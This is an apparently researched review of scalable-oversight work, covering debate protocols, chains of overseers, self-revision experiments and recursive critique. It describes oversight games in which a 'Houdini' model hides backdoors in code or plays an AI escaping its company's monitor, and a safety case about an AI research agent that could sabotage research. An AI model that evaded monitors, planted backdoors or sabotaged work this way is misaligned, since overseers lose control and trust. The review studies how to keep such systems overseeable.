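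Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep these gains close to zero. The prover's remaining reward then depends on how often its answers are right. They describe the estimator's computing needs as comparable to the prover's, but this holds only when each round has few subclaims, because their bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

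An honest prover can also win if it can answer every subclaim in its own argument and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, an adversary can destroy the majority by overturning two of the eight. When it picks the two at random, each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, overturning one random step is enough to change the conclusion. Each step has a one-in-100 chance of being picked, so ρ is 100.

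With an unstable argument, the estimator can move from a badly wrong probability to nearly correct ones without ever making an error large enough for the prover to exploit. An honest prover then loses. The protocol is therefore safe but less useful, because it rejects sound but unstable arguments along with the obfuscated ones it cannot distinguish from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Stability also affects how many debates training requires. The number needed for a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so five rounds take about a thousand debates when ρ is 4.

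The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it on the important problems, where those answers are unknown. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so individual answers can still be wrong. Stability was also hard to define. The definition in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error, which three new co-authors found and corrected in a version dated July 2026.

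Even a working protocol would be only part of a case for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. Four claims would have to hold: the agent has become good at debate, doing well at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays about as honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly address the second claim.

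### Checks in series and in parallel

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate from one generation to the next. They do if no layer ever repairs a mistake. For example, if each layer preserves a correct verdict 95% of the time, that verdict would have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving five layers and a 60% chance of surviving ten.

Leike and colleagues hoped to dampen errors by using groups of agents, or by training agents to look for earlier mistakes. In the two-rate calculation used for revision rounds, if each layer corrupts 5% of the correct verdicts it receives and corrects half of the wrong ones, the share of correct verdicts is 91% after five layers and never falls below 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or 90.9%. A long chain is therefore much less worrying if later layers can recognise earlier errors. This is hard in recursive reward modelling, because an agent that learned from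 faulty judgements may repeat them.

Several reviewers can also check the same answer in parallel. If each misses 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, three reviewers will all miss a given flaw only 0.8% of the time. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot that hides 10% of all flaws from every reviewer, and the other misses are independent. Three reviewers together then miss 10.1% of flaws, and adding more reviewers can't bring this below 10%. Models with similar training probably share blind spots, so extra copies of a model may add little to the first.

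Parallel review also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, and one objection is enough to reject an answer, three independent reviewers reject 14% of sound answers. Requiring two objections cuts this to 0.7% but raises the share of missed flaws from 0.8% to 10.4%. Irving and colleagues propose a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one remedy for bias in debate. By the same arithmetic, the vote would reduce the effect of individual judges' biases but do little about a prejudice that most people share.

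### How many layers to use

Adding a layer can make sense even if every layer is fallible, because each overseer can then supervise a model only slightly stronger than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In the chains they study, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model.

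They treat each link as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight. Every model receives a separate rating in each role, on the Elo scale from chess. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted these ratings to the results of games between up to 14 models. They then compared them with each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model was able enough to play, then to rise in a straight line, and to level off once the model had mastered the game. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

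The table gives the estimated chance of success in each of the four oversight games when the final Houdini is 400 points of general ability above the first Guard and each game uses its best number of layers.

| Game | The contest | As general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify and vote out one hidden enemy (Houdini) | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
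| Debate | A judge (Guard) chooses between two debaters (Houdinis) | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program and a Guard inspects the code | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and a Guard plays its monitor | Guards improve, Houdinis stay mostly level | 9.4% |

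Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. The Backdoor Code result may overstate the advantage of stronger attackers. Stronger Houdinis more often produced a working backdoor, but those backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard.

To find the best number of layers, Engels and colleagues divide the total gap in general ability, Δ, into n equal steps. Each Guard then faces a Houdini Δ/n points more able than itself. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities. The result is simplest if one point of general ability adds one point to the game rating in both roles. Let a be the Guard's head start, the number of points by which a Guard outrates a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

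p(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))^(−n)

With a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start of 400 points | 9.1% | 25.0% | 31.9% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| No head start | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

If the Guard has a head start, the first few extra layers help because they make every contest much easier. After four layers, the added chance of failure outweighs that benefit. Without a head start, the Guard is the underdog at every step, however small, so one layer is best.

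No general formula gives the best number of layers, so Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success for each number from 1 to 20. They also proved that one layer is best when there is no head start, and that for a very large head start the best number approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one layer for every 174 points. In the games where Guards improve faster than Houdinis, the best number of layers grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two layers are best over a middle range of gaps, and at larger gaps one layer is best again.

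The percentages for the four games are extrapolated from the fitted lines, because they assume a 400-point gap and the models' Chatbot Arena scores spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. Engels and colleagues also ran only single links, and multiplying the results assumes that success at one link does not affect the next. Their Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to deceive, which may differ from models that learned to deceive in training.

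A chain may also have to succeed more than once. Engels and colleagues consider what happens if developers repeat the whole process at regular intervals and any failure means a permanent loss of control. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the probability of still having control is below one half after seven repetitions.

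## Experiments in which a model revises its own answer

Only experiments can supply a model's correction and corruption rates, and the first prominent ones were those behind the 2023 dispute.

### The 2023 dispute

In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and rewrite their own answers for up to four rounds. The prompts included worked examples of each step, which encouraged the models to name a particular fault and a remedy in their feedback. When one program added up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model suggested the formula N(N+1)/2 and used it in the next version.

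GPT-4's largest gain was in dialogue. Judges preferred the refined reply 74.6% of the time and the first reply 25.4%, which the paper counts as a gain of 49.2 points. The average gain of about 20 points therefore mixes head-to-head preferences with ordinary test scores. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, and to only 28.8 by the third. The content of the feedback mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

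In mathematics, ChatGPT gave the feedback "everything looks good" on 94% of its own answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain from revision rose from almost nothing to more than five points.

Huang and colleagues showed how much the gains from self-revision can depend on outside help. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the answer key determined which answers it should revise. Without the key, a single round of review cut its accuracy to 38.1%. Even the gain with the key is weak evidence of reasoning, because each question has only five options. Replacing the wrong answers with random guesses among the remaining options would correct half of them on average within two rounds, raising accuracy to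 87.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell without the key because the wrong options often look relevant, and a request for review nudges the model towards one of them.

Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to an unclear initial prompt. The task was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt did not clearly say that every concept had to appear, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. In the original experiment, ChatGPT covered 44% of the concepts at first and 67% after revision. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to include every concept, a similar model covered 81.8% in a single call. Revising those answers lowered coverage to 75.1%.

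The two papers hardly disagree on mathematics, since one found no change and the other a fall. Part of the difference may come from how the models reviewed their answers. A reviewer that approves nearly everything can do little damage, whereas one of Huang and colleagues' prompts told the model to "find problems with your answer". A more neutral prompt did less harm to GPT-4-Turbo, which fell from 91.5% to 90.0% over two rounds, or three questions out of 200. But with the same prompt, Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

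So the stopping rule, the first prompt and the kind of task explain much of the dispute. The improvement reported in Self-Refine holds up mainly on tasks where people judge style or usefulness, and Huang and colleagues did not test those tasks.

### Later models on essays, law and code

Both 2023 papers tested models that are now obsolete. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested self-revision in 34 newer models on a wider set of tasks. Its 1,000 problems include university essay questions, California bar exam questions, mathematics and science. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it in up to four rounds. In the unaided version, the model had to decide for itself what to change and when to stop. In the guided version, it was told which checklist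 items it had missed.

| Model | First answer | After unaided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Unaided revision lowered the pass rate of 20 of the 34 models, but no model's pass rate changed by more than 2.6 points. Nine of the 11 commercial reasoning models improved slightly. Longer reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in every round, but the later rounds added no more improvement than they did with shorter reasoning.

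A strict pass mark can hide substantial changes in a model's answers. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate was nearly flat, but the share of judgements (apparently checklist items) counted as correct fell from about 45% for its first answers to 33% for its third. It also generated 70% less reasoning after the first answer. In later rounds it mostly checked that its existing solution was consistent and rarely tried another approach.

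To find out why unaided revision achieved so little, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist without saying which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 4.7% to 48.2%. In another test, models that received half of the checklist items as feedback fixed most of what the feedback covered but little of the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix problems but struggle to identify them.

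That may overstate the weakness. A checklist also shows what the examiners wanted, which an essay question may leave vague, and the experiment with the 20 to 30 concepts shows how much such information can improve an answer before any revision. An experiment could separate the effect of this information from the effect of revision by giving the model the checklist before it writes its first answer.

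The effect of revision also varied by subject, which the averages do not show. In law, unaided revision added 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both gained little in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern.

Repeating a vague request over more turns can do more damage. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models over 12 turns on research ideas, programming and hard mathematics, with 50 problems of each kind. On programming problems, the stronger models did best at the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests 90% of the time under one prompt. The stronger models' pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth turn, while the programs grew longer.

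The set-up explains some of that collapse. After the first turn, each model saw only its previous output and an instruction such as "Improve it", without the original task. A model could therefore make defensible changes, such as making a program faster or more general, and still fail tests written for a specification it could no longer see. Deployed systems usually keep the specification, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how they would behave.

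The same protocol produced a large gain in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 turns, and to about 82% when it was told to elaborate on each step. These figures are somewhat doubtful, because many of the answers accepted as correct must have come with poor arguments. The marker was a Gemini model that had the correct solutions, and by the last turn it rated the soundness of Llama's reasoning at only 3.7 out of 10 on average.

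### How the form of the answer changes the result

A model revising its answer can restructure it if the question is open, but can only switch between options if the question is multiple-choice. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in both forms, with up to five rounds of revision. One set of questions was about what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and the other was about facts that people often get wrong.

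Open-ended answers improved in the first one or two rounds, as the models fixed obvious mistakes, and then stopped improving or got worse. The models kept changing their answers, but more of the later changes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers changed much less. The fixed options lowered both the correction rate and the corruption rate, so the models seldom recovered from a wrong first choice but kept most of their right answers.

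Revision can lower accuracy even when a question has fixed options. GPT-3.5 lost half of its accuracy on Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, which offer only one other answer to switch to. Accuracy also fell for 10 of 28 models on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning, for a total of 39 of 82 cases.

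Some of the gains in the other 43 may come more from a weak first pass than from good reviewing. Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 25.5 points on grade-school maths, started at 17%. That is very low for such easy problems, given that the older (though larger) Llama-2 started at 62% in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A second pass has plenty to fix when the first runs out of space or gives its answer in a form the marking program cannot read.

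Zhang's checks show how such details affect the results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its token limit before finishing its working on 650 of 1,319 first attempts and 546 revisions, so its small loss on this test is weak evidence of how it revises completed work. For OLMo-3-7B, the procedure kept the original answer unless the model explicitly asked for a change, and the model answered the same 533 questions correctly both times.

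### When a wrong draft is worse than no draft

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a draft is a useful starting point for revision by giving models wrong drafts. They used eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles, and kept only problems that the models supplying the drafts sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. Eleven reasoning models attempted each problem both from scratch and after reading one or two wrong drafts, which they were told to verify before answering.

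Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 47.0% from scratch and 16.9% after one wrong draft. The strongest models' accuracy fell much less. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. On the previous year's problems, one wrong draft did not change Gemini 3 Pro's score.

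Accuracy after a wrong draft measures how often a model corrects the error, and accuracy from scratch measures how well the same model does without a draft. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-20B would therefore have scored almost three times as high by discarding the wrong drafts as by revising them. This comparison only approximates self-correction, because a small group of models wrote the drafts for all the models. It also leaves out correct drafts, which generally raised accuracy.

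Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop where it revised its own previous answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Average accuracy over 16 runs gradually declined. The accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts rose steadily as the number of attempts increased.

Their explanation is that errors left in the context bias later reasoning towards similar errors. They tested it with the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the forks. They measured how similar two attempts were by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models produced trees closer to the draft's than when they started from scratch. They reused parts of its structure even when they did not copy its answer.

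Cheng and colleagues told models that the draft was wrong and warned them against copying it, but accuracy on most tests stayed well below what they scored when answering from scratch, so failure to notice errors is not the whole problem. The researchers also looked separately at runs in which a model had correctly rejected the draft by itself. In these runs, Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes beat their usual score, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly, which suggests that a model can reject a draft without being able to start afresh.

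Cleaning up the draft before using it helped, but took at least twice the computing. Training GPT-OSS-20B to restart after it detected an error also helped. On one competition, this raised its accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. However, the trained model made worse use of correct drafts.

### A case where more rounds helped

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found large gains from repeated revision in *Refining Over Resampling*, whereas the results above make it look like a poor use of computing. Their method starts eight independent solutions to a maths problem and takes each through four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result and corrects it. The method then takes a majority vote over the eight final answers.

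With refinement, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, scored 58.0% on a standard set of 500 maths problems, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised attempts. Ministral-8B rose from 59.2% to 65.8% on the same set. On Olympiad problems, however, Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with refinement (22.5%) than when a separate reward model picked the best of its eight attempts (24.0%).

The comparison holds the number of starting attempts constant, but not the amount of computing. Eight attempts, each followed by four rounds of three calls, take 104 calls to the model, while the simple vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a vote with equal computing. When they grouped attempts at competition problems by meaning, 32 attempts contained only about 2.5 distinct approaches on average, so extra samples mostly repeated earlier ones. A larger vote is therefore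 unlikely to have closed the whole gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the smaller gains for the other models are harder to attribute to refinement.

Self-critique also contributed less than the method's description suggests. Without the critique step, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%, so critique accounts for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained. Most of the gain came from repeated rewriting, or from the extra computing it involved.

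More rounds did not always help either. With eight starting solutions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0% on a set of 40 competition problems after two rounds, 27.5% after three, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. The drop in the fifth round is only two problems and could easily be chance.

The conflict with *Contextual Drag* is smaller than it appears. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 26% with a single attempt, so the break-even condition was easy to meet. The eight solutions also develop separately, so a bad draft can affect only later drafts of the same solution, and the final vote can discard those. GPT-OSS-20B had neither of these advantages in its loop.

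### Errors in a model's own text

Another explanation for failed self-correction is that models overlook mistakes in text they treat as their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same errors in the user's message in one condition and at the start of the model's own reply in the other. In the second condition, the error appeared as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. The errors ranged from simple ones such as "1 + 1 is 3" to faulty steps in grade-school problems and real mistakes that a version of GPT-4 had made in harder mathematics.

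Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (correction rate for errors in the model's own reply) / (correction rate for the same errors in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. Each model was given the same errors in both places, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

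Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since people who write example answers for models rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which had rewarded them for recovering from mistakes, did not show the blind spot.

The role of authorship is less clear. An error in a user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while an error of its own comes partway through the reply, when the model is most likely to carry on. Adding "Wait" interrupts the reply without changing who appears to have written the error. A revision round also interrupts it, so Tsui's result doesn't directly explain why revision rounds fail. The result fits better with Silver and colleagues' finding that models sometimes correct planted errors partway through a response,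 and it suggests that how often they do so depends heavily on the text that comes next.

### Knowing which answers to leave alone

To correct an answer, a model has to decide that the answer is wrong, find the error and produce a better one. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built a method called Thought-ICS to test these abilities separately. The model writes its reasoning one complete thought at a time. If the answer is judged wrong, the model identifies the first faulty thought. The system then deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

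Removing the faulty part of a draft from the context avoids some of the trouble with wrong drafts. But it works only if the model finds the first error, because any earlier error stays in the remaining text. Samanta and colleagues tested eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of reasoning problems. The models located the first error more reliably when the reasoning was divided into separate thoughts than when it was written continuously, as is usual, and this advantage grew with model size.

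Thought-ICS improved results by 20–40% when an answer key was used to decide which answers needed correcting. This figure is open to Huang and colleagues' objection to answer keys. However, a version that used the same key with ordinary continuous reasoning improved less, and less evenly, so the way Thought-ICS laid out its reasoning probably did help.

Samanta and colleagues still found a net gain when the models had to judge their own answers, but they report that existing methods could introduce more errors than they corrected. They identify verification as the main obstacle.

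Sometimes a model labels its answer wrong but cannot find any faulty thought. Thought-ICS treats this as a warning sign, so it stops and keeps the answer, whereas a method that requires a rewrite would change it.

### Perfect feedback and imperfect revision

If verification is the obstacle, a perfect verifier should remove it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, using writing tasks whose rules a program can check exactly. The first kind of task required a given number of words and certain fixed phrases. The second required specific words in set positions, and the third required a given number of sentences while also forbidding certain words or limiting sentence length. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, for example that the text was 12 words too long. The model had up to eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at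 once. Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks of each kind.

Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so complete feedback was almost always enough for the best models on these tasks. Among the other models, size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, compared with 72.6% for the 70B version and 56.0% for Qwen3 32B.

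Differences in the first drafts did not explain this. Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models revise the same drafts to an exact length. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time, while GLM-4 succeeded 8.3% of the time. Llama did better with other models' drafts than with its own.

To see what went wrong, the researchers kept the draft constant and varied only the number of words to add or remove. Each model responded in a characteristic way that recurred on new texts. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to expand. Another Qwen3 model typically left the length unchanged for any request between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Such a model could receive a correct report in every round and still never reach the target. Further training after the initial text-prediction stage changed these patterns but did not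 always make the corrections more accurate.

Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and runs that did so were less likely to succeed later. This looks like another effect of old attempts in the context, so Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier dialogue but kept the current draft and its feedback. This changed how often models stopped repeating earlier drafts, but did not reliably raise their final success.

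Counting words is a specialised skill, and a model that is bad at it may still follow an error message in code well. But the experiment separates two possible causes of a low correction rate that earlier studies had combined. The model may lack information about what is wrong, or it may have exact information and still make the wrong change.

### Revision for bias and toxicity

Huang and colleagues left open whether self-correction might work better for safety than for reasoning. The main evidence at the time came from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Ganguli, Askell and colleagues found that large models gave less biased answers when told to avoid bias. The effect grew with model size and with training on human feedback. Those experiments mostly added an instruction to the question without asking the model to revise its answer, so they are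 evidence more about following instructions than about revision.

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters revise their answers five times. One test described people from different social groups and asked which of them had done something. The correct answer was always that the text did not give enough information to tell. On questions about age, Mistral-7B was right 58.6% of the time without self-correction, 87.0% when instructed not to rely on stereotypes, and 99.3% when it also reasoned before answering.

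The change was smaller when the models continued passages of text. Mistral's average toxicity score fell from 0.053 to 0.043 when it revised its own text unaided, and to 0.022 when a separate model supplied criticism, so external feedback again helped more than self-review.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models recognised their own improvements by showing them two of their continuations from the same series of revisions and asking which was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than revision had reduced toxicity. In a related test, Mistral had to name the group that a passage stereotyped, and for four of six kinds of bias it did worse with its revision history in view than without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the correction is superficial, also citing earlier work in which revised answers looked better but the models' internal activity showed much the same signs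 of bias or toxicity.

That conclusion concerns how the correction makes replies less toxic and does not dispute that it does. A superficial correction is a reason to doubt that the improvement will carry over to unfamiliar situations, which these experiments did not test. The main results report scores only for the last round, so they do not show whether the later rounds contributed anything.

A more basic weakness of the bias scores is that a model could get 100% by answering "the text does not say" to every question, since that was always the correct answer. When the only feedback was that the answer was unknown, Mistral scored 99.8% on questions about gender, slightly more than the 98.6% it scored with a real critique. A fair test of revision would also need passages that identify the person, where refusing to answer is a mistake.

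## Experiments in which people and models judge critiques

Unlike a model revising its own answer, a critic can leave the corrections to someone else. Either a person or another model may read and judge the critique.

In the early experiments, people judged the critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied self-critiquing models, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's critiques also help people find flaws in computer code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critics in this work sometimes invented problems, and that larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A second level of critique might catch the invented problems.

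### A chain of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing an answer, and whether the task keeps getting easier at higher levels. Two people, or two runs of a model, each answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A level-1 critic assesses the reasoning in both answers and then answers the question. A level-2 judge reads the question, the two answers and two critiques, and also gives an answer. A level-3 judge reads all of that plus two level-2 judgements. Any critic or judge may reject all the earlier answers and choose a different option.

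The participants' instructions include an example from a Chinese reading test, a question about which of four options did not show the value of traditional crafts. One respondent chose farm tools, and the other chose medical pottery because the passage mentioned only kitchen pottery. Two critics preferred the pottery answer. A level-2 judge agreed with them but found one critic's argument against the farm-tools answer insufficient.

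The scores are indirect evidence of how hard critiques are to judge, because they record whether the last person chose the right option, not whether that person judged the critiques correctly.

A level-2 judgement uses five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the judgement itself. Wen and colleagues compared it with two alternatives that also used five pieces, a majority vote over five answers and a vote over three critiques of the same two answers. A level-3 judgement uses seven pieces, so they compared it with votes over seven answers, five critiques or three level-2 judgements. They also calculated a "naive vote", the majority among the answers the judge had read, to check whether the judge did better than a simple count of those answers.

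### People judging people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced at labelling data, and gave them five tests of 64 questions each. They assigned people to levels at random and allowed up to 20 minutes per question.

| Test | Single answer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best vote with the same effort as level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 60.8% |
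| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | not tested | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | not tested | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | not tested | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level on every test, but most of the rise came from putting more work into each question. In mathematics, a vote over five single answers reached 81.8% and a vote over three critiques reached 86.6%. The level-2 judges scored four points higher than the critique vote. On the other four tests, their lead over the best vote was at most about one question in 64, and in Chinese reading they had no lead.

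The level-3 results are similarly modest. In mathematics, the score rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, or from 58 correct answers to 60, which could easily be chance. In English, the difference was four questions. Level 3 beat the best vote with equal effort by 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English.

The judges beat the naive vote by a wider margin, scoring 90.6% against 81.3% at level 2 in mathematics. But the naive vote gives the original answers as much weight as the critiques, which are more accurate. A judge who copied one of the two critiques at random would also have beaten the naive vote, scoring about 82.5%.

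Wen and colleagues also cite time and confidence as signs that the task became easier. In English, the average time per question fell from 18.4 minutes for an answer to 14.2 minutes at level 3, and confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The 14.2 minutes include only the time spent by the last judge, who had six earlier pieces of work to draw on.

### People judging models

Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics questions and an English test for English majors to study tasks on which the model is better than the person. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person gave the final judgement.

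| Test and model | Person alone | Person at level 1 | Person at level 2 | Person at level 3 | Model at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Average | 39.1% | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

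Nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The second level added 2.4 points on average. The third level was worse than the second by one, three and two questions in three of the four cases and better by five in the other, so the average barely changed.

People did contribute something of their own. At level 2, a person outperformed the model in three of the four cases when both had the same kind of material. But people's contribution shrank as the chain grew. At levels 1 and 2, they scored about 5.3 points higher on average than the model outputs they were judging, but only 2.2 points higher at level 3. Wen and colleagues report no voting baseline for this setting, so even some of that lead may come from people having two model outputs to compare.

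They also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Leaving out the questions it always got wrong matters for safety. A person who depends on the model's critiques is most likely to be misled on those questions, because the critiques are likely to support the same wrong answer.

### Models judging models

The gains mostly disappeared when no people were involved. Wen and colleagues ran a range of models on five sets of questions and found that critiques at all three levels were seldom more accurate than the models' first answers. They then examined two mid-sized open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions that each model answered correctly in one to six of ten runs. The table shows accuracy for the first answer and for critiques at levels 1, 2 and 3.

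| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 22.8 → 26.1 → 26.9 → 27.3% | 31.7 → 34.6 → 35.2 → 35.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 19.7 → 24.4 → 22.6 → 22.6% | 22.1 → 23.8 → 23.3 → 24.3% |
| Common misconceptions | 24.7 → 40.0 → 34.7 → 37.3% | 25.7 → 39.6 → 37.9 → 38.7% |
| Broad knowledge | 22.3 → 33.0 → 32.3 → 31.8% | 34.7 → 35.5 → 35.8 → 36.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading | 31.4 → 32.6 → 29.7 → 32.4% | 26.0 → 27.1 → 26.5 → 28.2% |

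The improvement from answers to level 1 is hard to interpret, because selecting questions with low initial accuracy can produce a gain by itself. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right. Over ten runs it will get some questions right seven times or more by luck, and the filter removes those. Its recorded accuracy on the remaining questions is about 50%, but fresh answers to them would still be right about 60% of the time, an apparent gain of ten points without any critique. Removing the questions with no right answers has the opposite effect because it discards the unluckiest results, so the size of the distortion is unclear.

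Comparisons between critique levels are safer, since the filter was based only on the answers. From level 1 to level 3, Gemma's accuracy rose by 1.2 points in mathematics and fell on the other four sets. Qwen's rose by between 0.4 and 1.3 points on four sets and fell by 0.9 on the other. These differences between the models are small and may not be real.

Wen and colleagues also separated the cases by what the judge had read. When both of the judgements below were wrong, Qwen found the right answer between 1% and 2% of the time at every level, while Gemma found it 13.6% of the time at level 1 but only 2.7% at level 3. When one was right and one wrong, both models chose correctly about half the time. The higher levels therefore hardly ever introduced a right answer that was missing below, and they were poor at choosing it when it was present. At level 1, Gemma also rejected the right answer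 in more than a third of the cases where both respondents had given it.

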